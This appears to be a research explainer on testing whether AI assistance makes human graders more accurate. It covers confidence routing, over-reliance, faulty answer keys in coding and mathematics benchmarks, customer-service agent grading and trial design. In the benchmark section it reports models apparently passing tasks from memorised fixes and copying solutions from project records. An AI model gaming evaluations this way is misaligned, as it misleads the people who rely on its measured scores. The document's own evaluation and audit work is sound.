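The improvement is more credible because it was clearer on sentences the AI had judged correctly (8 points, p = 0.009), where good evidence should help most. Bridgers had described splitting the results this way in her talk, more than a year before the paper appeared, so the researchers did not think of it only after their overall results disappointed them.

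The researchers repeated part of the trial with a bonus for accuracy. Graders who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right doubled their pay for the hour. With the bonus, unassisted graders scored 68.9% and those with evidence scored 72.4%. The difference was in the same direction as before, but smaller and not statistically significant.

The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance either. With it, unassisted graders' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Graders who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences, even with the bonus. Earlier research had found that bonuses reduce over-reliance, but these graders may have wanted to be accurate and been unable to tell when the AI was wrong.

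### Does routing work on new data?

The researchers chose the confidence threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the best accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, then reported the accuracy on those same sentences. This tends to exaggerate the gain, since a threshold can look best partly by luck. The exaggeration is probably small here, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone and 0.62 worked again when they collected new grades from people. However, they did not test the threshold on new sentences.

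In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 follow-up that Jain directed, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about 4 more correct answers out of 952.

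In the test most like Google DeepMind's, on facts that require a web search, accuracy rose 1.6 points, from 86.7% to 88.3%. This gain is the same as in the original trial but amounts to only 3 of 180 questions. Overall, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached about 78% accuracy. GPT-5-mini's confidence was too poor a guide to identify those questions. On deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

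Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. They interpret this as over-reliance, although accuracy did not fall below the unassisted level. Most of the improvement did come from people adopting correct suggestions.

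### Practised graders no longer needed the help

The 91.3% total comes from a later round than the 89.3% for unassisted people. The researchers opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before, because they needed more grades per sentence to take majority votes. The extra 2 points therefore reflect the participants' experience and the additional votes as well as the evidence.

In a third round, the researchers compared assisted and unassisted people from this more experienced pool. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that less experienced graders scored with evidence.

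With majority votes and the same threshold, the combined system scored:

| Who graded the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, later round | 91.3% |
| Unassisted people, third round | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, third round | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdict, third round | 89.3% |
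| People with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, third round | 88.9% |

In the third round, evidence added 0.2 points to the total, or about 4 sentences, and the researchers found no significant benefit. The fullest assistance lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. An organisation that adopted it because it helped on sentences the AI got right would be making its graders less accurate.

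Practice could explain the higher unassisted scores, especially since some participants had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams. But the researchers did not follow a fixed group of people over time, so scores could also have risen because better graders were more likely to return. Some people took part in more than one third-round group, so unassisted graders may have learned how to check facts by watching the AI do it. In that case, the comparison would miss this benefit of assistance.

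The size of the majority vote's improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for the unassisted first round, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The third-round figure is 85.8%, so the improvement is either about 5 points or about 1. The individual scores don't have this discrepancy.

These results support routing more strongly than assistance. Every combined system beat the AI alone, including those in which people saw misleading verdicts. The support for showing graders evidence is limited to inexperienced graders and comes from a single result that is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

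### How good is a key made by three fact-checkers?

The answer key qualifies as a held-out criterion. The graders did not see it, and a separate pool of people labelled the sentences without using the AI fact-checker. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but their description of the key gives no agreement rate for the three labellers, so the key's reliability is unknown.

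If each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, which leaves about 54 of the 1,918 labels wrong. That is more than the 30 sentences gained by sending the low-confidence ones to unassisted people.

As with QuALITY's key, random mistakes in the labels would mostly shrink the measured difference, but mistakes that the labellers share with the graders could create one that isn't there. Suppose a false claim appears on many websites, and both the labellers and the ordinary graders believe it while the AI finds a better source. The AI then counts as wrong and the graders as right. Correcting one such label would add a point to the AI's score and take one from the graders', so about 15 such errors among the 280 low-confidence sentences would account for the graders' whole lead of 30. There is no sign that this happened,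 but trained labellers are also most likely to struggle with low-confidence sentences.

Jain and colleagues expect such keys to become harder to make. As AI systems approach experts' accuracy, disagreement between them will no longer be good evidence that the AI is wrong. Researchers could then be unable to tell whether people with assistance are improving. Some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good way to produce labels.

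In an online discussion of the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people remain the source of information about human values, so an AI's behavior can't match those values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They accept that people can misjudge their own values when they lack time, expertise or good incentives. A critic replied that people's answers also change with how a question is framed and what they have read, which makes it doubtful that a single correct answer exists for the answer key to record.

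Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better graders from people and AI systems. A reader commenting on its announcement, *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, asked how it would produce labels for subjects where reasonable people could disagree, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. A majority vote among three people can settle whether a sentence about strawberries is accurate, but on those subjects it may only record which view two of them happened to hold.

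## When the answer key is wrong: coding, mathematics and agent benchmarks

A computer can mark code or a mathematical answer without a vote among labellers, but people still have to write the tests and work out the answers. In 2026 OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI audited three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that developers had used to report progress. They found faults in a large share of the tasks they checked.

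### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a report of a problem that the project's programmers later fixed. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass hidden tests taken from that fix without breaking anything that already worked. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and discarded those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

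That review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The new audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They confirmed serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a good solution that uses another name fails.
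- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description mentions a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests cover them all.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests are most likely among tasks that a good model keeps failing. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty tasks would be 16.4% of the total. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would then score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

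Some models solved faulty tasks, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of the software. Because such a test rejects correct solutions that differ from the original, it favors models that have seen the original, which distorts comparisons between models as well as their scores.

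OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In another, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's published estimate is about 30%.

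The engineers formed their own view first but could read the AI analysis before settling on a label, so the two reviews aren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate omits any faults the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but it doesn't count tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

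The engineers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The top score also suggests that some passes were undeserved. The two counts of broken tasks leave only 482 to 531 sound ones, but the best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks, so at least 56 to 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. Some of these solutions may have been correct and happened to satisfy the tests, but others may have been incomplete or copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

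Even fair tests don't check everything a project's maintainers consider when they decide whether to merge a change, such as whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. As OpenAI points out, programmers write these tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. Passing them is good evidence that the bug is gone, but weaker evidence that maintainers would want the code. To measure how often maintainers would reject passing changes, researchers can ask them to review a random sample without telling them who wrote each one.

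### Wrong answers in mathematics

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. A model submits a short program whose output must equal a stored answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check the flagged problems. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

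Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is the pattern to expect from wrong stored answers. If a share e of the answers is wrong, and nobody gives the same wrong answer by accident, then:

Measured score = true score × (1 − e)

If all the errors had made the stored answer wrong, e would be 0.42, and models that could solve 80% and 90% of the problems would have scored 46% and 52%. These scores would rank the two models correctly, but readers would badly underestimate both.

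Access to the answers is a separate concern. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of its problems, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the two groups for the original version of the benchmark. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the hardest set had only 20 held-out problems, so the comparison could have missed a substantial advantage from having the solutions.

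AI-assisted audits are much cheaper than having specialists rework every problem, but models can overlook flaws. The Decoder's *math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes a test that deliberately included 99 problems with contradictions or no clear answer. No model identified the flaw in even half of them. The models were trying to solve the problems, not audit them, and newer ones may do better. Still, an auditor can't assume a problem is sound just because a model answered it confidently.

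A program can check every step of a formal proof without a stored answer, but a successful check doesn't establish that the written proof people read is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's written proof of the Navier–Stokes problem with the version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

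### Three ways to grade a customer-service agent

AI agents act as well as write, so they can write polite replies and still cancel the wrong booking. The benchmark tau2-bench tests agents with simulated airline and retail customers. Its built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored solution. Companies seldom have stored solutions for real customers' requests, so they often use an AI grader to read the transcript.

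To find out whether the two methods are interchangeable, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applied both to 2,160 conversations. The AI grader was GPT-4.1-mini:

| | AI grader passes | AI grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Built-in scoring fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

They agreed on 56.2% of conversations, with a kappa of only 0.07. Yet when the AI grader judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

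To see which method was right, Im and a colleague from the same organisation labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the stored solutions or any automated verdict. They agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa of 0.69), less well on whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone (0.48), and poorly on whether it had followed company policy (0.31). They then settled their differences by discussion.

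Im also tested a rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. On handling the request, built-in scoring matched the human graders 82% of the time, the rule 77% and the AI grader 58%. Passing every conversation would have matched them 57% of the time. On policy, none of them beat always answering "compliant", but that result is hard to interpret because the human graders' agreement with each other was low.

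The stored solutions were imperfect too. If the human judgments were right, built-in scoring wrongly failed 11% of conversations and wrongly passed 7%. Im cites another analysis of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes broke policy even when the final database matched the stored solution.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused. The AI grader passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. A much stronger grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With it, Sol failed all 11, but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had found correct in every respect.

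The rule also caught all 11, but this was almost guaranteed because it detects unexpected changes. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which people thought the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong. Built-in scoring caught 40, Sol without the policy caught 34, and the rule caught 24. In most of the cases the rule missed, the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

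### When people check only what an AI grader flagged

Reading an agent's whole record takes so long that researchers may have people check only the errors an AI grader reports. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts this way for customer-service and coding agents. AI graders examined each step, and three experienced data scientists decided whether each flagged step contained an error and whether the grader had explained it properly. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.78 on a trial batch of 15 records. They confirmed about 88% of the best grader's flags, and its explanation was also right in about 65%.

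These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are right. They don't measure recall, the share of real errors that the grader flags, because nobody searched the unflagged steps. Suppose a grader flags 100 steps and 88 contain errors, so its precision is 88%. Its recall is 80% if the records contain 110 errors in all, but only 20% if they contain 440. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that they put precision ahead of recall. The reviewers also read the grader's explanation before judging each flag, which may have persuaded them to accept some incorrect ones.

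Checking a random sample of unflagged steps would give a rough estimate of how many errors were missed. If people check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 50 missed errors among 5,000 unflagged steps.

### Counting a reported error as a hallucination

Grading errors are especially harmful when they are more common in one of the groups being compared. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case from the author's own research. Rodrigues had three AI agents plan a trip together and gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When all the agents could read each other's messages, the hallucination score assigned by an AI grader rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the wrong destination had spread through the team.

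The grader was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it flagged an agent for mentioning the wrong city even when the agent was reporting that the booking record listed that city by mistake. Sharing messages gave the agents more mistakes to report, which raised the score.

Rodrigues had AI graders from three companies regrade the saved messages and separate false claims that an agent made itself from those it attributed to someone else:

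Change in all false mentions = change in own false claims + change in reported false claims

0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (rounded)

The small fall in agents' own false claims was not statistically significant. The booking agent's teammates attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of 50 messages and adopted it in none. Rodrigues withdrew his earlier claim that sharing messages had spread the error. But no person has checked the new labels yet, and he found a small increase in agents' own false claims in some of his later tests.

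### What errors in the key do to a measured gain

As with QuALITY's key, random errors in an answer key shrink the measured gain. If a pass/fail key is wrong on a random 10% of outputs, a true accuracy of 80% appears as 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and one of 90% appears as 82%, so a real gain of 10 points shrinks to 8. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the smaller gain, a study with separate groups would need roughly 420 graded outputs per group instead of 200.

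If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the key, the result can be much worse. In this example there are 100 outputs, 10 of which have the wrong label:

| | Truly right, key correct (90) | Truly right, key wrong (10) | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unassisted | 72 | 8 | 80% | 74% |
| People assisted, unrelated errors | 81 | 9 | 90% | 82% |
| People assisted, shared errors | 72 | 0 | 72% | 82% |

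In the last row, people accept all 10 of the assistant's mistakes, and the answer key counts each one as correct. A study would report the same gain of 8 points in both assisted cases, although true accuracy rose by 10 points in one and fell by 8 in the other. If the assistant in the last row had also corrected 8 verdicts among the other 90 outputs, true accuracy would be unchanged at 80%, but the measured gain would be 16 points.

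### How to repair a key

One repair is independent re-adjudication, in which new reviewers relabel outputs without seeing the old label or the assistant's verdict. They need to review a random sample as well as the outputs where the assistant and the key disagree. If they review only the disagreements, their corrections can raise the assistant's measured accuracy but never lower it, and they miss the errors that the assistant and the key share.

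Audits should cover passes as well as failures. Suppose tests pass 800 of 1,000 programs, and an audit of the 200 failures finds that 40 were correct. The corrected pass rate is 84%. But if 80 of the passing programs are wrong, the true rate is 76%, so auditing only the failures moved the estimate from 80% to 84%, further from the truth. Auditors also make mistakes, and researchers can plant faults to measure how many the auditors miss, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT.

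Using several kinds of answer key makes it less likely that one shared mistake decides the result. For code, researchers could combine tests with maintainers' decisions. For agents, they could check the database and have people read the transcript. Where no test exists, an expert panel can supply another key, though its members may share blind spots. A gain that appears on only one key needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

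Finally, a study should report how reliable its key is, including the labellers' agreement before discussion and the error rate in a random re-check. If reviewers find 20 wrong labels among 200, the error rate is 10%, give or take 4 points. If the errors are random, a measured gain of 8 points corresponds to a true gain of 9 to 11 points. The 20 mislabelled outputs also give a rough test for shared errors. An assistant that is wrong on 15% of outputs overall should be wrong on about 3 of those 20. If it is wrong on 12, either those outputs are unusually hard or the assistant and the key share a source of error.

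## How to test whether assistance improves accuracy

Suppose a company has people grade a chatbot's answers about drug interactions and wants to know whether an AI assistant would make the grades more accurate. The company needs a criterion to score the grades against, the right groups to compare, and enough graders and items (the outputs they grade) to tell a real gain from luck.

### Choosing a criterion

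Every kind of criterion misses some errors:

| Criterion | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wrong answers to questions with a settled answer | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and errors in the key |
| Executable tests | Code that fails on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs, and code that works but is hard to maintain |
| Planted errors | Whether graders overlook a known error, even if they all do | Whether other problems they report are real, and natural errors of a different kind |
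| Untimed expert panel | Faults that take judgment to see, such as unclear advice | Errors that the experts share |
| Later real-world outcomes | Harm that nobody foresaw | What would have happened to outputs that nobody used |

Real-world outcomes are usually an incomplete criterion for accuracy. If reviewers approve 700 of 1,000 code changes, failures in use can reveal wrong approvals, but nobody learns how many of the 300 rejected changes would have worked. Where the risk is low, a company can release a random sample of rejected outputs to find out. Outcomes also depend on factors other than the quality of the output. For example, a patient can follow bad advice and stay well.

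An expert panel should have no time limit, like the readers who made QuALITY's answer key.

The company could combine several criteria. Pharmacists could write an answer key for known drug interactions and judge whether the rest of the advice is usable. It could also plant errors to cover dangers too rare to turn up in a sample.

### Keeping the criterion held out

The test requires a criterion made without the assistant and hidden from both the graders and the assistant. These conditions are easy to break by accident. An assistant with web search may find a published answer key, or developers may tune the assistant on items that closely resemble the test.

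Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in medicine in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. They work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. They warn that two images of one patient are not independent, so both should go in the development data or both in the test data. They also prefer test data from other hospitals, or at least from another period. By the same reasoning, a company that tunes its assistant on a question about lithium and ibuprofen shouldn't test it on a reworded version.

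The criterion also has to cover both misses and false alarms, so the test needs good outputs as well as bad ones. Researchers often add extra bad outputs because a random sample would contain too few. This doesn't in itself change sensitivity or specificity, but it does change overall accuracy. Suppose that assistance raises the share of bad outputs that graders fail from 50% to 80%, and lowers the share of good outputs they pass from 95% to 90%:

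| Accuracy | Trial where 50% of outputs are bad | Real use where 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| People unassisted | 72.5% | 92.8% |
| People assisted | 85.0% | 89.5% |

Assistance raises accuracy by 12.5 points in the trial but lowers it by about 3 in real use. For every 1,000 real outputs, assisted graders would catch 15 more bad ones and wrongly fail about 48 more good ones. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for drug advice, but the trial's accuracy figure does not show it. Researchers should therefore test outputs that resemble the ones people will grade, and reweight the results if the mix differs.

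Finally, researchers need to know how reliable the criterion is, because errors in it can shrink a gain or create a false one.

### Which comparison supports which claim

A full trial needs four sets of grades for the same items:

- Unassisted people grade with the tools they would normally have, such as web search.
- The AI system grades alone.
- Assisted people see the AI's help before grading.
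- A fixed rule, such as routing by the AI's confidence, combines separate human and AI grades.

The fixed rule requires no extra grading, because researchers can calculate its result from the unassisted and AI grades. Suppose that unassisted people score 70%, the AI alone 80%, assisted people 82% and the fixed rule 85%:

| Claim | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance makes people more accurate | Assisted people − unassisted people | +12 points |
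| People improve on the AI's own grades | Assisted people − AI alone | +2 points |
| Showing people the AI's output works better than keeping the grades separate | Assisted people − fixed rule | −3 points |

The first two results are positive, so the combination is complementary. But the company would get more accurate grades if its graders and the AI worked separately under the fixed rule. If it hadn't tested that rule, it would have bought the assistant.

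Each comparison also needs a split by whether the assistant was right. If assistance adds 6 points when the assistant is right and costs 20 when it is wrong, the overall effect depends on how often it is right:

Overall effect = share right × 6 − share wrong × 20

An assistant that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by 3.4 points, but one that is right 75% of the time lowers it by 0.5. A company that saw only the overall gain would not know that a less reliable assistant, or harder questions, could turn it into a loss.

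A good assistant makes few mistakes, so a trial may contain too few of them to measure their effect. One solution is to add mistakes deliberately. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes a pilot study in which radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, with the AI's results altered to include eight false alarms and four misses. But invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so collecting extra items on which the assistant really was wrong and reweighting the results is better. Researchers can also plan in advance to compare results when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, a protocol for a trial on detecting fractures, lists as outcomes the AI's accuracy without clinicians and whether clinicians make more mistakes when the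 AI is wrong.

### What past experiments on human-AI combinations found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

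| What the human-AI combination is compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Assistance helped people on average, but an organisation would have done better by using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Human-AI combinations did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g of −0.27) than on tasks where they created something (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Most grading is a choice between fixed options. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

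Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with a study in which the AI was 73% accurate at each task. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with help, which was better than either alone. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages poorly predict the effect of any particular assistant.

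Most of the experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results. The other results, more than 90% of the total, came from experiments with no AI-alone baseline, so they can't show whether people and AI do better together than the AI does alone.

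In the newer review, human-AI combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. These patterns are exploratory because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others. AI agents did nearly all the searching, selection and data extraction for the review. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy against an independent standard.

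The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated. The preprint of the earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reports signs that studies were more likely to be published if assistance had helped. It also notes that average performance can be the wrong measure. If people catch rare but very serious errors, it may be worth keeping people involved even when the AI is more accurate overall.

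### Making the comparison fair

Random allocation helps keep the better graders from ending up in one group. The groups should also start at the same time, since people who sign up on a weekday morning may differ from those who sign up at night. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* launched all the groups in its main rounds together. In the round that compared kinds of assistance, it also kept anyone from joining more than one of the ten groups.

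Researchers should choose any threshold in a fixed rule, such as a minimum confidence, on one set of items and test it on another. They should preregister the trial by publishing the main comparison, the planned analysis and the rules for excluding people before they collect data. Exclusions can change a result considerably, as they did when Bowman and colleagues left out their best participants.

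The assisted and unassisted groups need the same time limit, and time spent reading the assistant's output has to count toward it. Researchers should also record how long graders actually take, because an assistant that leaves accuracy unchanged but halves grading time may still be worth having.

A single session can't show how graders will perform after months of practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, people made about 30 judgments in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their accuracy. When people received both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). When people received explanations but no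 feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

None of these studies randomly assigned feedback, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Feedback is also rarely available in real grading, because companies usually need graders when they don't know the right grades. A company can still give feedback during training, on items it won't use in the test, and then measure both groups again at intervals. One measurement isn't enough, because practised graders may no longer benefit from evidence, as happened in Google DeepMind's later rounds.

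### Radiology's model: many readers and many cases

Radiologists have an established design for testing AI assistance, the multi-reader multi-case study. Several radiologists (the readers) interpret images from many patients (the cases) with and without AI. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the FDA often recommends this design to companies that want to sell a new device, and the experts who set the reference standard are commonly separate from the readers. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives companies formal guidance on testing software that helps radiologists detect disease.

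In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every case under both conditions. In a split-plot study, researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers sees only its own cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists the usual precautions. Readers don't know which patients are ill or how common illness is in the sample, they see cases in random order, and they often wait at least a month before seeing the same case again.

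*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* gives a simple example. The researchers divided 480 prostate scans among 16 readers, 30 each. Each reader interpreted 15 scans with AI and 15 without, then reread them four weeks later with the conditions switched. This gave each scan an assisted and an unassisted reading from the same person. Half the scans had their assisted reading first, so practice between the sessions would not systematically favour either condition.

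The analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples. If 100 people grade the same 20 outputs, the trial has 2,000 grades, but another 20 outputs might give a different result. A suitable model for correct and incorrect grades is:

Log-odds of a correct grade = a + b × assistance + grader effect + item effect

Assistance is 1 for an assisted grade and 0 for an unassisted one, so b measures the effect of assistance. The grader effect reflects how accurate each person is, and the item effect reflects how easy each output is to grade. Statisticians call these crossed random effects because each person grades many items and many people grade each item. A fuller model also lets the effect of assistance vary by person and by item.

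When the same readers judge the same cases with and without AI, an analysis that ignores this pairing usually makes the results look too certain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* combined lung-nodule detection studies with this design. None reported the data needed to account for the pairing, so the review warns that its own intervals are probably too narrow.

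### How many grades are needed

Suppose that the company wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. It accepts the usual 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If every grade were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

But grades from the same person are not independent, because some people are better graders than others. If each person grades m items and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number grows by a factor called the design effect:

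Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 36 grades per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75. The company needs about 3,430 grades in each group, or 96 people. Asking each person for more grades helps less and less:

| Grades per person | Grades needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,930 | 162 |
| 36 | 3,430 | 96 |
| 100 | 7,430 | 75 |

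A crossover design, in which each person grades 18 items with assistance and 18 without, needs about 66 people in total instead of 192, because differences in skill between people cancel out. The calculation assumes that assistance helps everyone equally and that grading in one condition doesn't affect grading in the other. The second assumption is doubtful if people learn from the assistant, because they may then grade better without it too.

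These figures also leave out differences between items. Suppose the benefit of assistance varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 items, the average benefit has a standard error of at least 20 / √100 = 2 points, however many people grade them. The chance of detecting a 5-point gain is then at most about 70%. To reach 80%, the company would need at least 126 items, even with unlimited graders.

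Comparing assisted people with the AI alone needs a separate sample-size calculation, because that difference is often smaller than the gain over unassisted people. Recchia and colleagues chose a sample of 192 to have an 85% chance of detecting a small advantage over the model.

### A trial of assisted court review

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a trial from July 2026, follows much of this design. When a debt buyer sues someone who doesn't respond, a court can rule for the buyer, but only if the documents meet certain legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests for these rulings a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks seven requirements, recommends a verdict on each and quotes the passages it relied on.

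In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Both groups had 80 minutes of training, the same checklist and at most 10 minutes per case, and they worked in separate rooms. Other law students provided the reference labels without using the assistant, spending about 14 minutes per case. Three of them labelled each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The researchers had developed the assistant on 20 cases and kept another 168 for testing.

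Agreement between the labellers was moderate to substantial, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements that at least one case failed. The labellers had similar training to the trial participants, so both groups may have misread the law in the same way.

Each group contributed 204 case reviews, with seven verdicts in each. The table gives approximate results, calculated from the published rates:

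| Who reviewed | Average accuracy | Defects caught (of 89) | Sound requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unassisted | 88% | 67 | 145 |
| People assisted | 94% | 75 | 77 |
| AI alone | 93% | not reported | not reported |
| Nobody (accept everything) | 94% | 0 | 1,339 accepted, 0 rejected |

Assisted reviewers caught slightly more defects than unassisted reviewers, made about half as many false rejections, and took 26% less time per requirement. The gain over unassisted review was statistically significant. The gain over the AI alone was about one point and not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that reviewers and AI together do better than either alone.

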